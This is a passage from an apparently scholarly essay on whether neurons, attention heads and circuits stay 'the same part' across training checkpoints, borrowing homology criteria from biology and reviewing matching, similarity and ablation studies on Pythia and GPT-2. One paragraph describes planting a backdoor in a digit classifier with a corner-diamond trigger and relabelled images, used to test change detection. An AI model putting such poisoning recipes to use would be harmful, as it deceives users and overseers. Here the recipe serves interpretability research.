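### Why the index lasts within a run

Ainsworth and colleagues compare separate runs, but their algebra also helps to explain why the order holds within a single run. A training step adds a correction to each weight and never exchanges two neurons, so network A could become network B only if its weights moved there gradually. Halfway along the straight line between the two, both neurons would have incoming weights (2, 0.5), bias −1 and outgoing weight 0.5. For the input (2, 1), each neuron would give 3.5, and the network would output 3.5 instead of 5. If 5 was the right answer, the network would have to get worse before it reached B,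 which is no better than A.

This is not a proof, because training can take routes other than the straight line, and the loss in a real run does not fall at every step. But the gradient does not systematically push towards an exact swap, so one would be a strange coincidence.

Partial exchanges are much easier to imagine. Head 3 might gradually stop attending to the previous token while head 9 in the same layer starts doing so, with every weight still in its original position. The loss might fall throughout because other parts of the network are improving.

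The index is also only a label in a file. If someone reordered one checkpoint's heads while converting it to another format, its outputs would not change, but comparisons by index with the other checkpoints would be wrong.

### Matching neurons between networks

Researchers can try to compare networks trained from different seeds by finding a reordering of the neurons that aligns them. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this with four image-recognition networks that had different random starting weights but almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They recorded each neuron's responses to a large set of images, then correlated them with the responses of every neuron in the same layer of another network.

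They paired neurons in two ways. The first matched each neuron with its most correlated partner, even if several neurons shared that partner. The second gave each neuron a partner of its own and maximised the total correlation. Some pairs matched almost perfectly, but many neurons had no good partner even when sharing was allowed. The table gives the proportion of neurons in one network that had no correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other.

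| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that two networks may divide the same work among different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six neurons to represent faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one procedure will pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. They therefore also tried predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. This took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The method worked poorly in the three later layers, for reasons they did not fully understand.

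Ainsworth and colleagues aligned whole networks instead. One of their three methods matches activations, much as Li and colleagues had done. Another ignores the data and looks for the reordering π that brings the weights of network B as close as possible to those of network A:

minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖².

An exact solution is infeasible for networks of realistic depth, so the program improves the order of the units in one layer at a time while holding the other layers fixed. This usually takes seconds to minutes. The third method, which requires the most computation, learns the reordering by training and also uses the data.

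They tested the result by mixing the weights of the two networks in varying proportions. Without matching, the mixtures performed badly, for the reason that the average of networks A and B in the example outputs 3.5. The loss barrier measures the damage. It is the highest loss of any mixture minus the average loss of the two original networks:

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λπ(θ_B)) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)).

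All three methods brought the barrier to zero for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Weight matching also did so on a set of small colour photographs when the networks were wide enough. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the barrier fell by 67%.

These procedures assume that corresponding neurons sit in the same layer, so they cannot match a head in layer 5 with one in layer 6. The reordering methods also assume that each neuron has exactly one counterpart and that the two networks differ mainly in the order of their parts. The last assumption does not always hold. Ainsworth and colleagues could not remove the barrier between narrow networks, or between networks early in training. They also constructed two solutions that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training did not produce them. They note that features can move between layers, which reordering within a layer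 cannot correct.

To compare more than two networks, the original procedure aligns each network with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that this average may be a poor network, since averaging unmatched networks is what causes the damage. It proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the merged networks. Pairwise matching is a problem for homology because the matches need not be consistent. Neuron 1 in network A might match neuron 5 in B, and neuron 5 in B might match neuron 8 in C, while the best direct match in C for neuron 1 in A is neuron 2. Homology by descent doesn't have this problem, as long as the parts are compared in the same respect throughout.

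Matching pairs neurons because their responses or weights are similar, and across seeds that similarity is homoplasy. Within a run, a neuron's index pairs it across checkpoints without relying on similarity, so matching can be used to check that pairing. A researcher could match the neurons at step 2,000 with those at step 143,000 by their activations and count how many are matched to themselves. If a neuron's best match is elsewhere in the layer, its role may have moved. Li and colleagues suggested, as future work, correlating the features of one network across training to see which form early and then change little.

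A related result suggests that a slot's starting weights partly determine its later role. Ainsworth and colleagues report that Benzing and co-workers could also connect the untrained networks by applying a reordering found at the end of training. The final correspondence was therefore already present, in some form, in the random weights.

### Trott's axes of correspondence

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) gives the closest thing to a list of homology criteria for networks. He asks when a finding about a circuit in one model should hold for another, and what it would mean for two models to have "the same" circuit. He follows neurophysiologists, who compare cells across brains by their gene expression, function, timing and wiring, although no two brains are identical. His five axes are meant for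 comparing separate models. The last column of the table extends them to checkpoints of one run, which Trott does not do.

| Axis | Two mechanisms correspond if they | Between checkpoints of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | pass the same functional test | Applies directly |
| Positional | lie at the same absolute or relative depth | Trivial for a slot, informative for a mechanism that could have moved |
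| Developmental | appear at similar points in training | Does not apply, since there is only one history |
| Relational | interact with other components in similar ways | Applies, and the answer can change during the run |
| Configurational | occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space | Applies, but neighbouring checkpoints are similar anyway |

Trott regards function as the minimum requirement and the other axes as additional evidence. Induction heads do well on most of the axes. They pass the same tests in many models, form at similar times, tend to lie at similar relative depths, and by definition work with a previous-token head. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott adds that he knows of no work on whether induction heads also share a region of weight space.

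He tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He used Pythia models of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), with nine seeds each, at 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. The models read sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For every head h and every sentence of n tokens, Trott computed

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n,

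where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

The highest score in each model began to rise at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In a single curve fitted to all the models, the onset fell between steps 512 and 2,000. Trott correlated the curves of every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models the rise tended to start slightly earlier, be steeper and reach a higher peak.

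These correlations are good evidence of a shared onset, but weaker evidence of a shared history after it. Any two curves that stay low, rise once at about the same checkpoint and then stay high will correlate strongly, and there are few checkpoints after step 1,000 to show how the curves differ later. The curves also use the highest score from any head at each checkpoint, so one head could replace another without a visible break in the curve. Trott does plot individual heads for layers 3 and 4 of the 14M models, where heads emerged at similar checkpoints in each seed.

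Agreement in depth was weaker. The 14M model has six layers of four heads, and its previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other consistency. When Trott scored heads by comparing their attention to the previous token with their attention to the current one, the findings on timing still held, but those on depth did not.

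Trott notes that he measured only where the heads attend. He did not intervene on them, so he cannot tell whether a head with a high score affects the model's predictions.

### What each kind of part has by way of position

Neurons and attention heads have slots in the architecture, so all three senses of position (index, depth and connections) apply to them. Within a training run, the index identifies the slot exactly, and depth adds no information because the slot's address already includes the layer. A head's connections are still informative, because the head can come to depend on different heads while staying in the same slot.

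A feature has no fixed position in a network unless a single neuron carries it, in which case it can be identified by that neuron's position. If a researcher extracts a list of features from each checkpoint separately, feature 212 in one list has no particular relation to feature 212 in the next. The activation space keeps its coordinates during a run, so a researcher can measure the angle between a direction at step 2,000 and a direction at step 143,000. But the direction that represents French text could turn gradually, provided the later layers adjusted to it, and a fixed direction could come to represent something else. The nearest evidence comes from comparing networks trained from different seeds. Li and colleagues conclude that such networks share small subspaces, each made up of all the combinations of a few directions, but that their neurons correspond to different directions within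 those subspaces.

A circuit's position consists only of how its parts connect with one another and with the rest of the network. This is almost the same as Geoffroy's principle, but networks violate his assumption that an organ cannot be transposed. A different attention head can take over the same place in a circuit, as happens in a circuit for subject-verb agreement whose leading head changes during training. The old and new heads would then count as the same part if identified by their connections, but as different parts if identified by their index.

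Biologists have long had the same kind of dispute about the three digits of the bird's wing. *The Evolution of HoxD-11 Expression in the Bird Wing* describes the conflict by comparing birds with alligators. In the alligator's forelimb, the first digit to form lies in line with the ulna, a forearm bone, and becomes digit 4. In the wing, the digit on that line becomes the hindmost of the three, so by embryonic position the wing has digits 2, 3 and 4. But in early birds such as *Archaeopteryx*, these digits have two, three and four bones, like digits 1, 2 and 3 of a crocodilian.

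One proposed solution is a frame shift, in which cells at positions 2, 3 and 4 began to develop as digits 1, 2 and 3. Another is that the digits kept their identities and the line of reference moved. In *New developmental evidence supports a homeotic frameshift of digit identity*, Salinas-Saavedra, Gonzalez-Cabrera and colleagues (2014) examined two genes that are inactive in the foremost digit of the wing, as they are in digit 1 of other limbs. This inactivity could mark whichever digit comes first, so they checked the rabbit's foot, where the foremost digit is digit 2. They favoured the frame shift. *Evidence against tetrapod-wide digit identities and for a limited frame shift* finds that gene activity in the digits varies so much between species that five fixed identities are doubtful. It concludes that only the foremost digit has shifted, which would make the wing's digits 1, 3 and 4.

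Embryologists have to work out which position a digit grew from, but a checkpoint file records an attention head's position, so the only uncertainty is whether the head is the same mechanism. If head 7 of layer 15 attends to the previous token at steps 2,000 and 143,000, the index shows only that both sets of weights belong to one slot. The head could have lost and regained that behaviour in between, or different later heads could use its output at the two steps. A researcher would have to intervene on the head at both steps, and at some of the steps between them, before calling it the same mechanism.

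## The criterion of special quality

Under Remane's criterion of special quality, close similarity in specific features is evidence that a slot still holds the same mechanism, something its position cannot show. If the head at step 143,000 shares many small details with the head at step 2,000, training is less likely to have dismantled the first mechanism and then built such a similar one by chance.

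### Matching details as a likelihood ratio

The criterion depends on a comparison of two probabilities:

likelihood ratio = P(matches | one mechanism persisted) / P(matches | two mechanisms formed separately).

The ratio divides the probability of the observed matches if the mechanism persisted by their probability if two mechanisms formed separately, so a value well above 1 favours persistence. Suppose a researcher compares two attention heads on ten independent yes-or-no details, and all ten match. If a persisting mechanism would keep every detail, the probability of ten matches is 1. If separately formed mechanisms would agree on each detail half the time, the probability is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the ratio is 1,024.

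Suppose that both heads are induction heads and that every induction head needs seven of the ten details. Heads that formed separately would always match on those seven and could differ only on the other three, so the chance of a full match rises to (1/2)³, or 1 in 8, and the ratio falls from 1,024 to 8. If the researcher initially thought separate formation was 20 times as likely as persistence, a ratio of 1,024 would make persistence about 51 times as likely as separate formation, while a ratio of 8 would still leave separate formation 2.5 times as likely as persistence.

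Real mechanisms also change while they persist. If a persisting mechanism keeps each of the three free details with probability 0.9, every match multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and every mismatch by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Three matches give a ratio of 5.8, but two matches and a mismatch give 0.65, which slightly favours separate formation.

Shared details count as separate evidence only to the extent that they are independent. A head's attention to the previous token in ten sentences is closer to one detail than to ten, because a head that does this in one sentence will probably do it in the others.

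Biologists have known since Darwin that useful similarities are weak evidence of common ancestry. According to *Did Darwin write the Origin backwards?* (Sober, 2009), Darwin took his key evidence for common ancestry from characters that natural selection had not caused. Selection can produce a useful trait twice, but it can't explain why two species share a useless or harmful one. *Common Ancestry* (Sober, 2024) assesses this idea with the Law of Likelihood, under which evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable. In a network, the equivalent of a useless trait would be a quirk, such as an induction head that fails to copy one particular token at both training steps.

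The rule has exceptions, since some adaptive similarities are strong evidence of common ancestry, as Sober notes in a comment published by the National Humanities Center (2010). Induction circuits in neural networks are a likely example. The circuit works only if the induction head reads from the same direction of the residual stream that the previous-token head writes to, but a great many directions would serve equally well. If the heads use the same direction at step 143,000 as at step 2,000, the match is good evidence of persistence, even though the direction is essential to the function.

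Helgeson (2016), in *Modus Darwin reconsidered*, argues that the inference from similarity to common ancestry has serious limitations and that Darwin did not reason this way. In any case, a likelihood ratio is only as reliable as the two probabilities in it. Biologists have tried to calculate such ratios from explicit models. *The common ancestry of life* describes one such attempt, Theobald's test of whether genes found in all three domains of life have a common origin. For networks, 0.5 and 0.9 are guesses, though the first could be estimated from the similarity between networks from unrelated seeds.

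### Details of neurons, heads, features and circuits

A neuron's identifying details are its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weights. An attention head has four weight matrices, which are easiest to compare in pairs. Leaving out scaling and information about position, the score that determines how much position i attends to position j is

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and the query-key matrix W_QK combines the query and key weights. The scores become shares of attention aᵢⱼ, and the head adds

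Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

at position i, where the output-value matrix W_OV combines the value and output weights. W_QK therefore determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies from there. The combined matrices are safer to compare than the four separate ones, because a change in the query weights can exactly cancel a change in the key weights.

The table separates details that the task largely determines from details that it leaves open. This division is inferred from how these parts work, and experiments could correct it.

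| Part | Details to compare | Dictated by the task | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Incoming weights, bias, outgoing weights | A response to some property that the network needs | How several neurons divide the work, and responses to unrelated inputs |
| Induction head | Query-key matrix, output-value matrix, attention pattern | Attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, and copying of that token | Where the head attends when nothing repeats, and which tokens it copies badly |
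| Feature for French text | Direction, and the inputs that activate it | Activation by French text | The direction itself, and activation by odd inputs such as English menus |
| Induction circuit | Edges between components, and their strengths | An edge from some previous-token head to the induction head | Which previous-token head it is, and any further edges |

The attention pattern is the easiest of these details to measure in an induction head, but it is also the most tightly constrained by the task, so two heads with identical patterns on repeated text may have little else in common. Their patterns on text without repetition would be better evidence, provided most heads do not behave alike there too.

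### Cosine similarity and centred kernel alignment

A network has far too many weights for anyone to compare them one by one, so researchers condense the comparison into a score. The simplest is cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, whatever their lengths. In 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia 160M's residual stream, the cosine of two random directions typically lies within about 0.04 of zero. A cosine of 0.5 between a feature's directions at two training steps would be extremely unlikely by chance if directions were random in this way. But real activations favour some directions over others, so chance values can be higher.

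Cosine similarity depends on the order of the numbers. Networks A and B in the earlier permutation example compute the same function, with their two neurons swapped. Writing out each network's weights and biases neuron by neuron gives two lists with a cosine similarity of −0.08. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, accept that the measure may still work within a training run, since training does not arbitrarily reshuffle the weights. But cosine similarity also treats all the weights alike, so a small change with a large effect on the output may hardly alter the score.

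Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations instead. A researcher gives both networks the same n inputs and records one layer's activations in tables X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher computes, in the linear version,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each table has only one neuron, this is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two neurons. For whole layers, CKA is high when inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. Its values run from 0 to 1.

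Reordering the neurons or rotating the activation space does not change CKA. The measure also ignores sign, so a neuron that is active only for French text and one that is silent only for French text can score 1. This is useful for comparing seeds but a disadvantage for establishing homology within a run. Separate mechanisms would be unlikely to use the same arbitrary direction, so a direction that stays the same for 100,000 steps is evidence of homology, but CKA discards this information. The score also depends on the chosen inputs and cannot show whether later layers use the activations.

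In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams describes linear CKA as the de facto standard in machine learning, one of well over 30 methods in use. Many of these methods overlap. For example, representational similarity analysis, which is popular in neuroscience, is equivalent to CKA when it includes subtracting averages.

Williams contrasts such geometric measures, which are symmetric, with scores for how well one system's activity predicts another's, which can be asymmetric. This asymmetry could be informative when comparing checkpoints, because if a network kept its early features and added new ones, its late activations should predict its early ones better than the reverse. Williams recommends reporting several measures because he does not expect any single one to capture everything.

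### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons or on a sample of inputs. It works only for networks in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying the usual nonlinear function, so the network's outputs are polynomials in its inputs.

Suppose one network has a single unit that computes 4x₁x₂. Another has two units, which compute (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and it subtracts the second result from the first. Their weights look different, but expanding the squares shows that the second network also computes 4x₁x₂. Two polynomials are the same function exactly when their coefficients agree, so a researcher can compare the networks on every input by comparing coefficients.

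In the version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, the tensor similarity of networks A and B is

sim(A, B) = E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E[‖A(x)‖²] E[‖B(x)‖²]),

where E is the average over random inputs x with normally distributed entries. A program can compute these averages exactly from the weights, without sampling any inputs. The score reaches 1 only if the output of one network is always the same positive multiple of the output of the other.

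They tested the score on a network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers. After training it normally, they added a backdoor by putting a small black diamond in a corner of 10% of the training images and changing the labels of those images to 9. The network then classified 96% of marked images as 9, while its accuracy on unmarked test images remained at 81%. For each measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides. A larger difference means the measure separates the two periods more sharply.

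| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on unmarked images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on marked images | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on marked images worked best, but it required knowing the mark in advance. Tensor similarity did not.

Tensor similarity also revealed changes that accuracy had missed. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single layer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped from chance to perfect, but the layer went on reorganising, and the frequencies it used for the calculation settled only near the end of training. Dating the mechanism by the jump in accuracy would therefore have placed its completion too early. In a two-layer language model with 101 checkpoints, older measures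 separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity divided the run into distinct stages.

Another of their experiments shows why even an exact comparison of functions cannot establish homology. They trained the digit network on 0 to 4, added the remaining digits one at a time, removed the 9s from the data and then put them back. Tensor similarity for the output 9 grouped the stage with the 9s removed with the stages before the network had seen any, and separated both from the stages with 9s. The stage after the 9s returned fell in the same group as the first stage with 9s. The network might have revived remnants of its old mechanism for recognising 9s or built another, but the score would be the same in either case if the resulting function were the same.

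The one-unit and two-unit networks above would also score 1, although they have different numbers of parts. However, random inputs are useful for the criterion of special quality. The task does not determine what a network does with inputs unlike any in its training data, so agreement on them is less likely to result from function alone. The main practical obstacle is that the exact calculation does not apply to ordinary transformers, including the Pythia models, because they are not polynomials.

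### Interpretive equivalence and Congruity

Two networks can also produce the same answers with different algorithms, and researchers may want to detect this without first working out either algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Here, an interpretation is a description of the algorithm at a chosen level of detail.

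Their procedure, Congruity, estimates this from activations. The researcher must already know which components belong to each network's circuit for the task. Changing components outside a network's circuit produces variants that should still use its algorithm. Congruity then tests whether network 1 is closer to a variant of itself or to network 2, and does the corresponding test for network 2. It measures closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn each network's activations into the other's.

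If s is the number of times that a network's own variant is at least as close, over n rounds of two comparisons each, then

Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If each network's own variant is always closer to it than the other network is, s/n is 2 and Congruity is 0. If a variant and the other network can't be told apart by their activations, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so s/n and Congruity are both about 1. If a network's own variant is closer in 130 of the 200 comparisons made over 100 rounds, s/n is 1.3 and Congruity is 0.7.

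The formula can also give a Congruity of 1 when the comparisons are perfectly predictable. Suppose that variants of network 1 are all very similar, variants of network 2 differ widely, and the distance between the two networks lies in between. Network 1 is then always closer to its own variant than to network 2, while network 2 is always closer to network 1 than to its own variant. This gives s/n = 1. Reporting the two halves of s separately would reveal such cases.

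The clearest test used networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva devised six algorithms, four that sort the list first and two that find duplicates by counting, and coded each directly into a transformer. They then generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

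Sun and Toneva next tested trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia 160M and the medium-sized GPT-2.

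A third experiment compared two tasks in GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token. The score was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence, which Sun and Toneva had expected to depend mostly on grammar. The score for articles and prepositions did not differ significantly from 0.48.

That figure is slightly higher than the 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, so a score in this range has no fixed meaning. Both tasks ran on the same model, which may explain part of the similarity. Two checkpoints of one run also have much in common regardless of what their mechanisms do, so a researcher would need a baseline before treating high Congruity between them as evidence of the same algorithm.

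Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far two interpretations can differ. With the smaller error terms combined into one, their upper limit is

difference between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between representations + error,

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the spreads of the networks that implement each interpretation. A vague interpretation fits many different networks, so its κ is large and the limit rules out little. The proofs also assume that small changes in a circuit cause proportionally small changes in the activations.

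Even a perfect Congruity score would show only that the algorithm is shared. Pythia 160M and Pythia 2.8B appear to solve the task with the same algorithm, but they come from separate training runs, so the similarity between their mechanisms is homoplasy.

### Whether the same function is enough

Circuit research usually identifies mechanisms by what they do, so two circuits that pass the same test are analogues in Owen's terms, as are two heads that pass the induction test.

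Trott treats shared function as the minimal standard for saying that two models have the same circuit. In his plain-language account, he explains that two circuits meet this standard if, for instance, knocking out each one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. He considers the objection that shared function is also sufficient, and replies that his other axes of correspondence are not necessary, but that they let researchers describe circuits with the same function that form at different times.

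His answer works for deciding whether two circuits do the same thing, but a shared function is neither sufficient nor necessary for them to be the same part. In Sun and Toneva's networks, sorting and counting gave the same answers, so the function did not determine even the algorithm. A homologue may have any function, so a head that stops copying tokens may still be homologous to its earlier self, considered as the head that reads from a particular head in an earlier layer.

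The likelihood ratio gives a further reason not to rely on function. If a researcher selects two heads because both pass the induction test, their functions are certain to match, whether one mechanism persisted or two formed separately. The ratio is therefore 1, and the match is no evidence for either history. The same is true of every detail that follows from passing the test, so only details that the test left open can distinguish the two histories.

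In *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, Griffiths argues that the literature on characters identifies parts by homology. He rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that biologists identify a part by the effect natural selection favoured it for, such as pumping blood in the case of the heart. He also argues that biologists often use "function" for the causal role a part actually has. Ablation measures a causal role too, so it can show what a head contributes at step 143,000, but not why training favoured that head at step 2,000.

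A function can still be homologous if it is itself the character being compared. Philosophers of biology who defend "homology of function" distinguish a part's activity, which is what it does, from its use, which is what it is good for. Contraction is an activity of muscle, and locomotion is one of its uses. An induction head's activity is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it, and its use is to improve predictions on repeated text. Different activities can have the same use, so a shared use suggests only analogy.

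Some philosophers judge whether two activities are homologous by comparing their organisation, meaning how each activity depends on smaller activities and contributes to larger ones, much as bones are matched by their relative position and connections. A researcher could make this comparison with ablations at steps 2,000 and 143,000, first removing a previous-token head to see whether the copying depends on it, then removing the induction head to see which later components change. If the same dependencies hold at both steps, including ones that another induction head could have lacked, there are grounds for calling the function homologous. If only the copying is the same, the two checkpoints share an ability, but whether it has a continuous history is still open.

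## The criterion of continuity through intermediate forms

Training looks ideal for applying Remane's criterion of continuity, by which anatomists match jaw bones with ear bones through intermediate forms. The fossil record has many gaps, which Darwin discussed in a chapter of *Origin of Species*, and most fossils are relatives of later animals rather than their direct ancestors. Researchers can save a network after every training step. Each saved copy is a direct ancestor of the later ones and still runs, so researchers can experiment on it.

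In practice, researchers depend on the checkpoints that others publish. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, count 609 checkpoints for each of a set of GPT-2 models trained at Stanford and about 1,454 for OLMo, an open model family, but none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Qwen 3. These gaps result from which checkpoints people kept, so anyone who trains a new model can avoid them.

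### The sorites objection

The density of intermediates also causes the main difficulty. Neighbouring checkpoints always resemble each other, so a chain of them links a mechanism to whatever replaced it just as well as to its own later form. The argument is a version of the sorites, the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, so a single grain should still be a heap. For head 9 of layer 8 in Pythia 160M, it goes like this:

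1. At step 2,000 the head carries out some mechanism, M.
2. One training step changes the head too little to turn one mechanism into another, so if the head carries out M at any step, it also carries out M at the next.
3. An unbroken series of such steps leads from step 2,000 to step 143,000.
4. Therefore the head carries out M at step 143,000.

The same reasoning works backwards, so the random weights at step 0 would already contain the finished mechanism. It also connects two runs that start from the same weights but train on different data, by going back through one run and forward through the other. For a single slot, the criterion could never rule out homology.

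The premise about small steps has some mathematical support. Xu and colleagues show that, under plain gradient descent with certain limits,

‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖ ≤ ηLG,

where x(t) is a layer's activation on a given input at step t, η is the step size, G is the greatest length of the gradient, and L limits how fast activations can change as the weights change. They add that real training may depart from these assumptions. In any case, the limit applies to one step. Over n steps it guarantees only that the total change is at most nηLG, so if each step can move an activation by 0.001, the 141,000 steps in the example can move it by 141.

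Similarity can decrease along a chain for the same reason. Suppose a researcher links two forms whenever their outputs have a correlation of at least 0.9. If the correlation is 0.9 between A and B and between B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62. After four links, the correlation between the first and last forms can be negative.

A researcher doesn't have to choose among philosophers' many solutions to the sorites. It would be enough to find something that must stay the same along the whole chain if the forms are homologous, but that could turn out to change. Comparing only the first and last forms would reject real homologies, such as the one between a jaw bone and an ear bone, which have little in common.

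### A stricter requirement

Ramsey and Peterson require every organism on the path between two others to have the trait. A version for networks would require the same components to keep a measurable causal effect on the same behaviour at every intermediate checkpoint. Neither Ramsey and Peterson nor the researchers who study training propose this extension.

To apply it, a researcher fixes four things in advance: a set of components C, a behaviour, a method of ablation, and a threshold δ above the noise in the measurements. If E(t) is the amount by which ablating C worsens the behaviour at checkpoint t, the mechanism continues from checkpoint a to checkpoint b only if

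E(t) ≥ δ for every checkpoint t from a to b.

This blocks the sorites argument, because a head whose effect shrinks by tiny amounts eventually falls below δ, and the chain ends there. The choice of δ is still partly arbitrary, and a different value may give a different date, but researchers would at least be disagreeing about a stated number.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, provide a good test case. They studied indirect object identification, a task in which the correct answer is the name that occurs only once. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name. In the 160M model, the correct name beats the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts at step 2,000, below the 50% expected by chance. Performance then recovers. The loss on ordinary text falls throughout this period, so it does not reveal the dip. Dahiya and Blondin found the same dip in all nine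 additional 160M runs they took from PolyPythias.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. By step 2,000, a group of heads copies the repeated name into the prediction. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the correct name's score by 0.80 relative to the repeated name's. In the mature model, another head lowers the repeated name's score. To find it, they ablated each head of the final model in turn and chose the one whose ablation most weakened the preference for the correct name. They then traced this head back through the checkpoints without repeating the selection at each one.

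The table gives the share of attention the chosen head directs from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the repeated name. It also gives the projection, which is how much the head's output directly raises or lowers that name's score.

| Model and head | Checkpoint | Attention | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, layer 8, head 9 | Step 2,000 | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| | Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
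| | Final | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410M, layer 12, head 12 | Step 2,000 | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| | Next one measured | 0.722 | −0.246 |
| | Final | 0.336 | −2.10 |
| 1B, layer 11, head 0 | Step 1,000 | 0.014 | −0.025 |
| | Final | 0.527 | −7.27 |

In the 160M model, attention to the second mention jumps from under 1% to 85% within 1,000 steps. A typical prompt has about 14 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each token about 7%. At step 2,000 the head gives far less than that to the token it will later attend to most, so it isn't performing a weaker version of its later function. The slot is continuous, but its mature mechanism seems to begin after step 2,000.

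The two measurements also develop at different times. By step 3,000, attention has reached 91% of its final value but the projection only 22%. In the 410M model, attention falls by more than half after its early rise, while the projection grows more than eightfold. A researcher who dated the suppressor head by its attention would therefore place its origin well before most of its suppression developed.

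Attention and projection only describe the head, and the stricter requirement calls for ablations. In the final 160M model, ablating the suppressor head lowers the preference for the correct name by 2.66, although the preference stays positive on 78% of prompts. For early checkpoints, the best evidence comes from two of the Stanford GPT-2 models. Ablating the future suppressor head had almost no effect at step 1,500, but at the end of training it lowered the preference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. These results fit a late origin, but meeting the requirement would take far more than two checkpoints.

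Dahiya and Blondin also copied the mature head's weights into the same slot of the 160M model at step 2,000. The average preference changed from −0.753, in favour of the wrong name, to +0.849, which is 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410M and 1B models, the same operation moved the preference 68% and 41% of the way. Much of what the suppressor head depends on was therefore in place before the head worked. This suggests that the head was a new part added to an older arrangement, somewhat like the right ventricle in Lankester's example of the heart.

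Another of their experiments shows why the direction of the effect matters. Replacing the activations at the second mention of the repeated name in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model improved the preference by 0.953 at step 2,000 and worsened it by 4.123 at the end of training. The state at that position has a large causal effect at both points in training, so it could count as continuous under a requirement that ignored direction. But if the effect changes gradually from harmful to helpful, it must pass through zero.

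The requirement can be too strict. Ablating a working component may change nothing because other components compensate. The requirement also rules out any mechanism that moves to another slot, as in the circuit for subject-verb agreement. In other cases it is too lenient, because a head can keep affecting a behaviour while the way it does so changes completely. A researcher should therefore look for compensation before concluding that continuity has broken, and check details that the task does not determine before concluding that a mechanism has persisted.

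### Following one head or choosing the best head each time

Dahiya and Blondin follow a fixed slot. The alternative is to test every head at every checkpoint and take the best one each time, as Trott did when he plotted the highest previous-token score in each model. The results can differ a good deal, as these invented scores show:

| Checkpoint | Head A | Head B | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
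| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 (A) |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 (A) |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 (B) |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 (B) |

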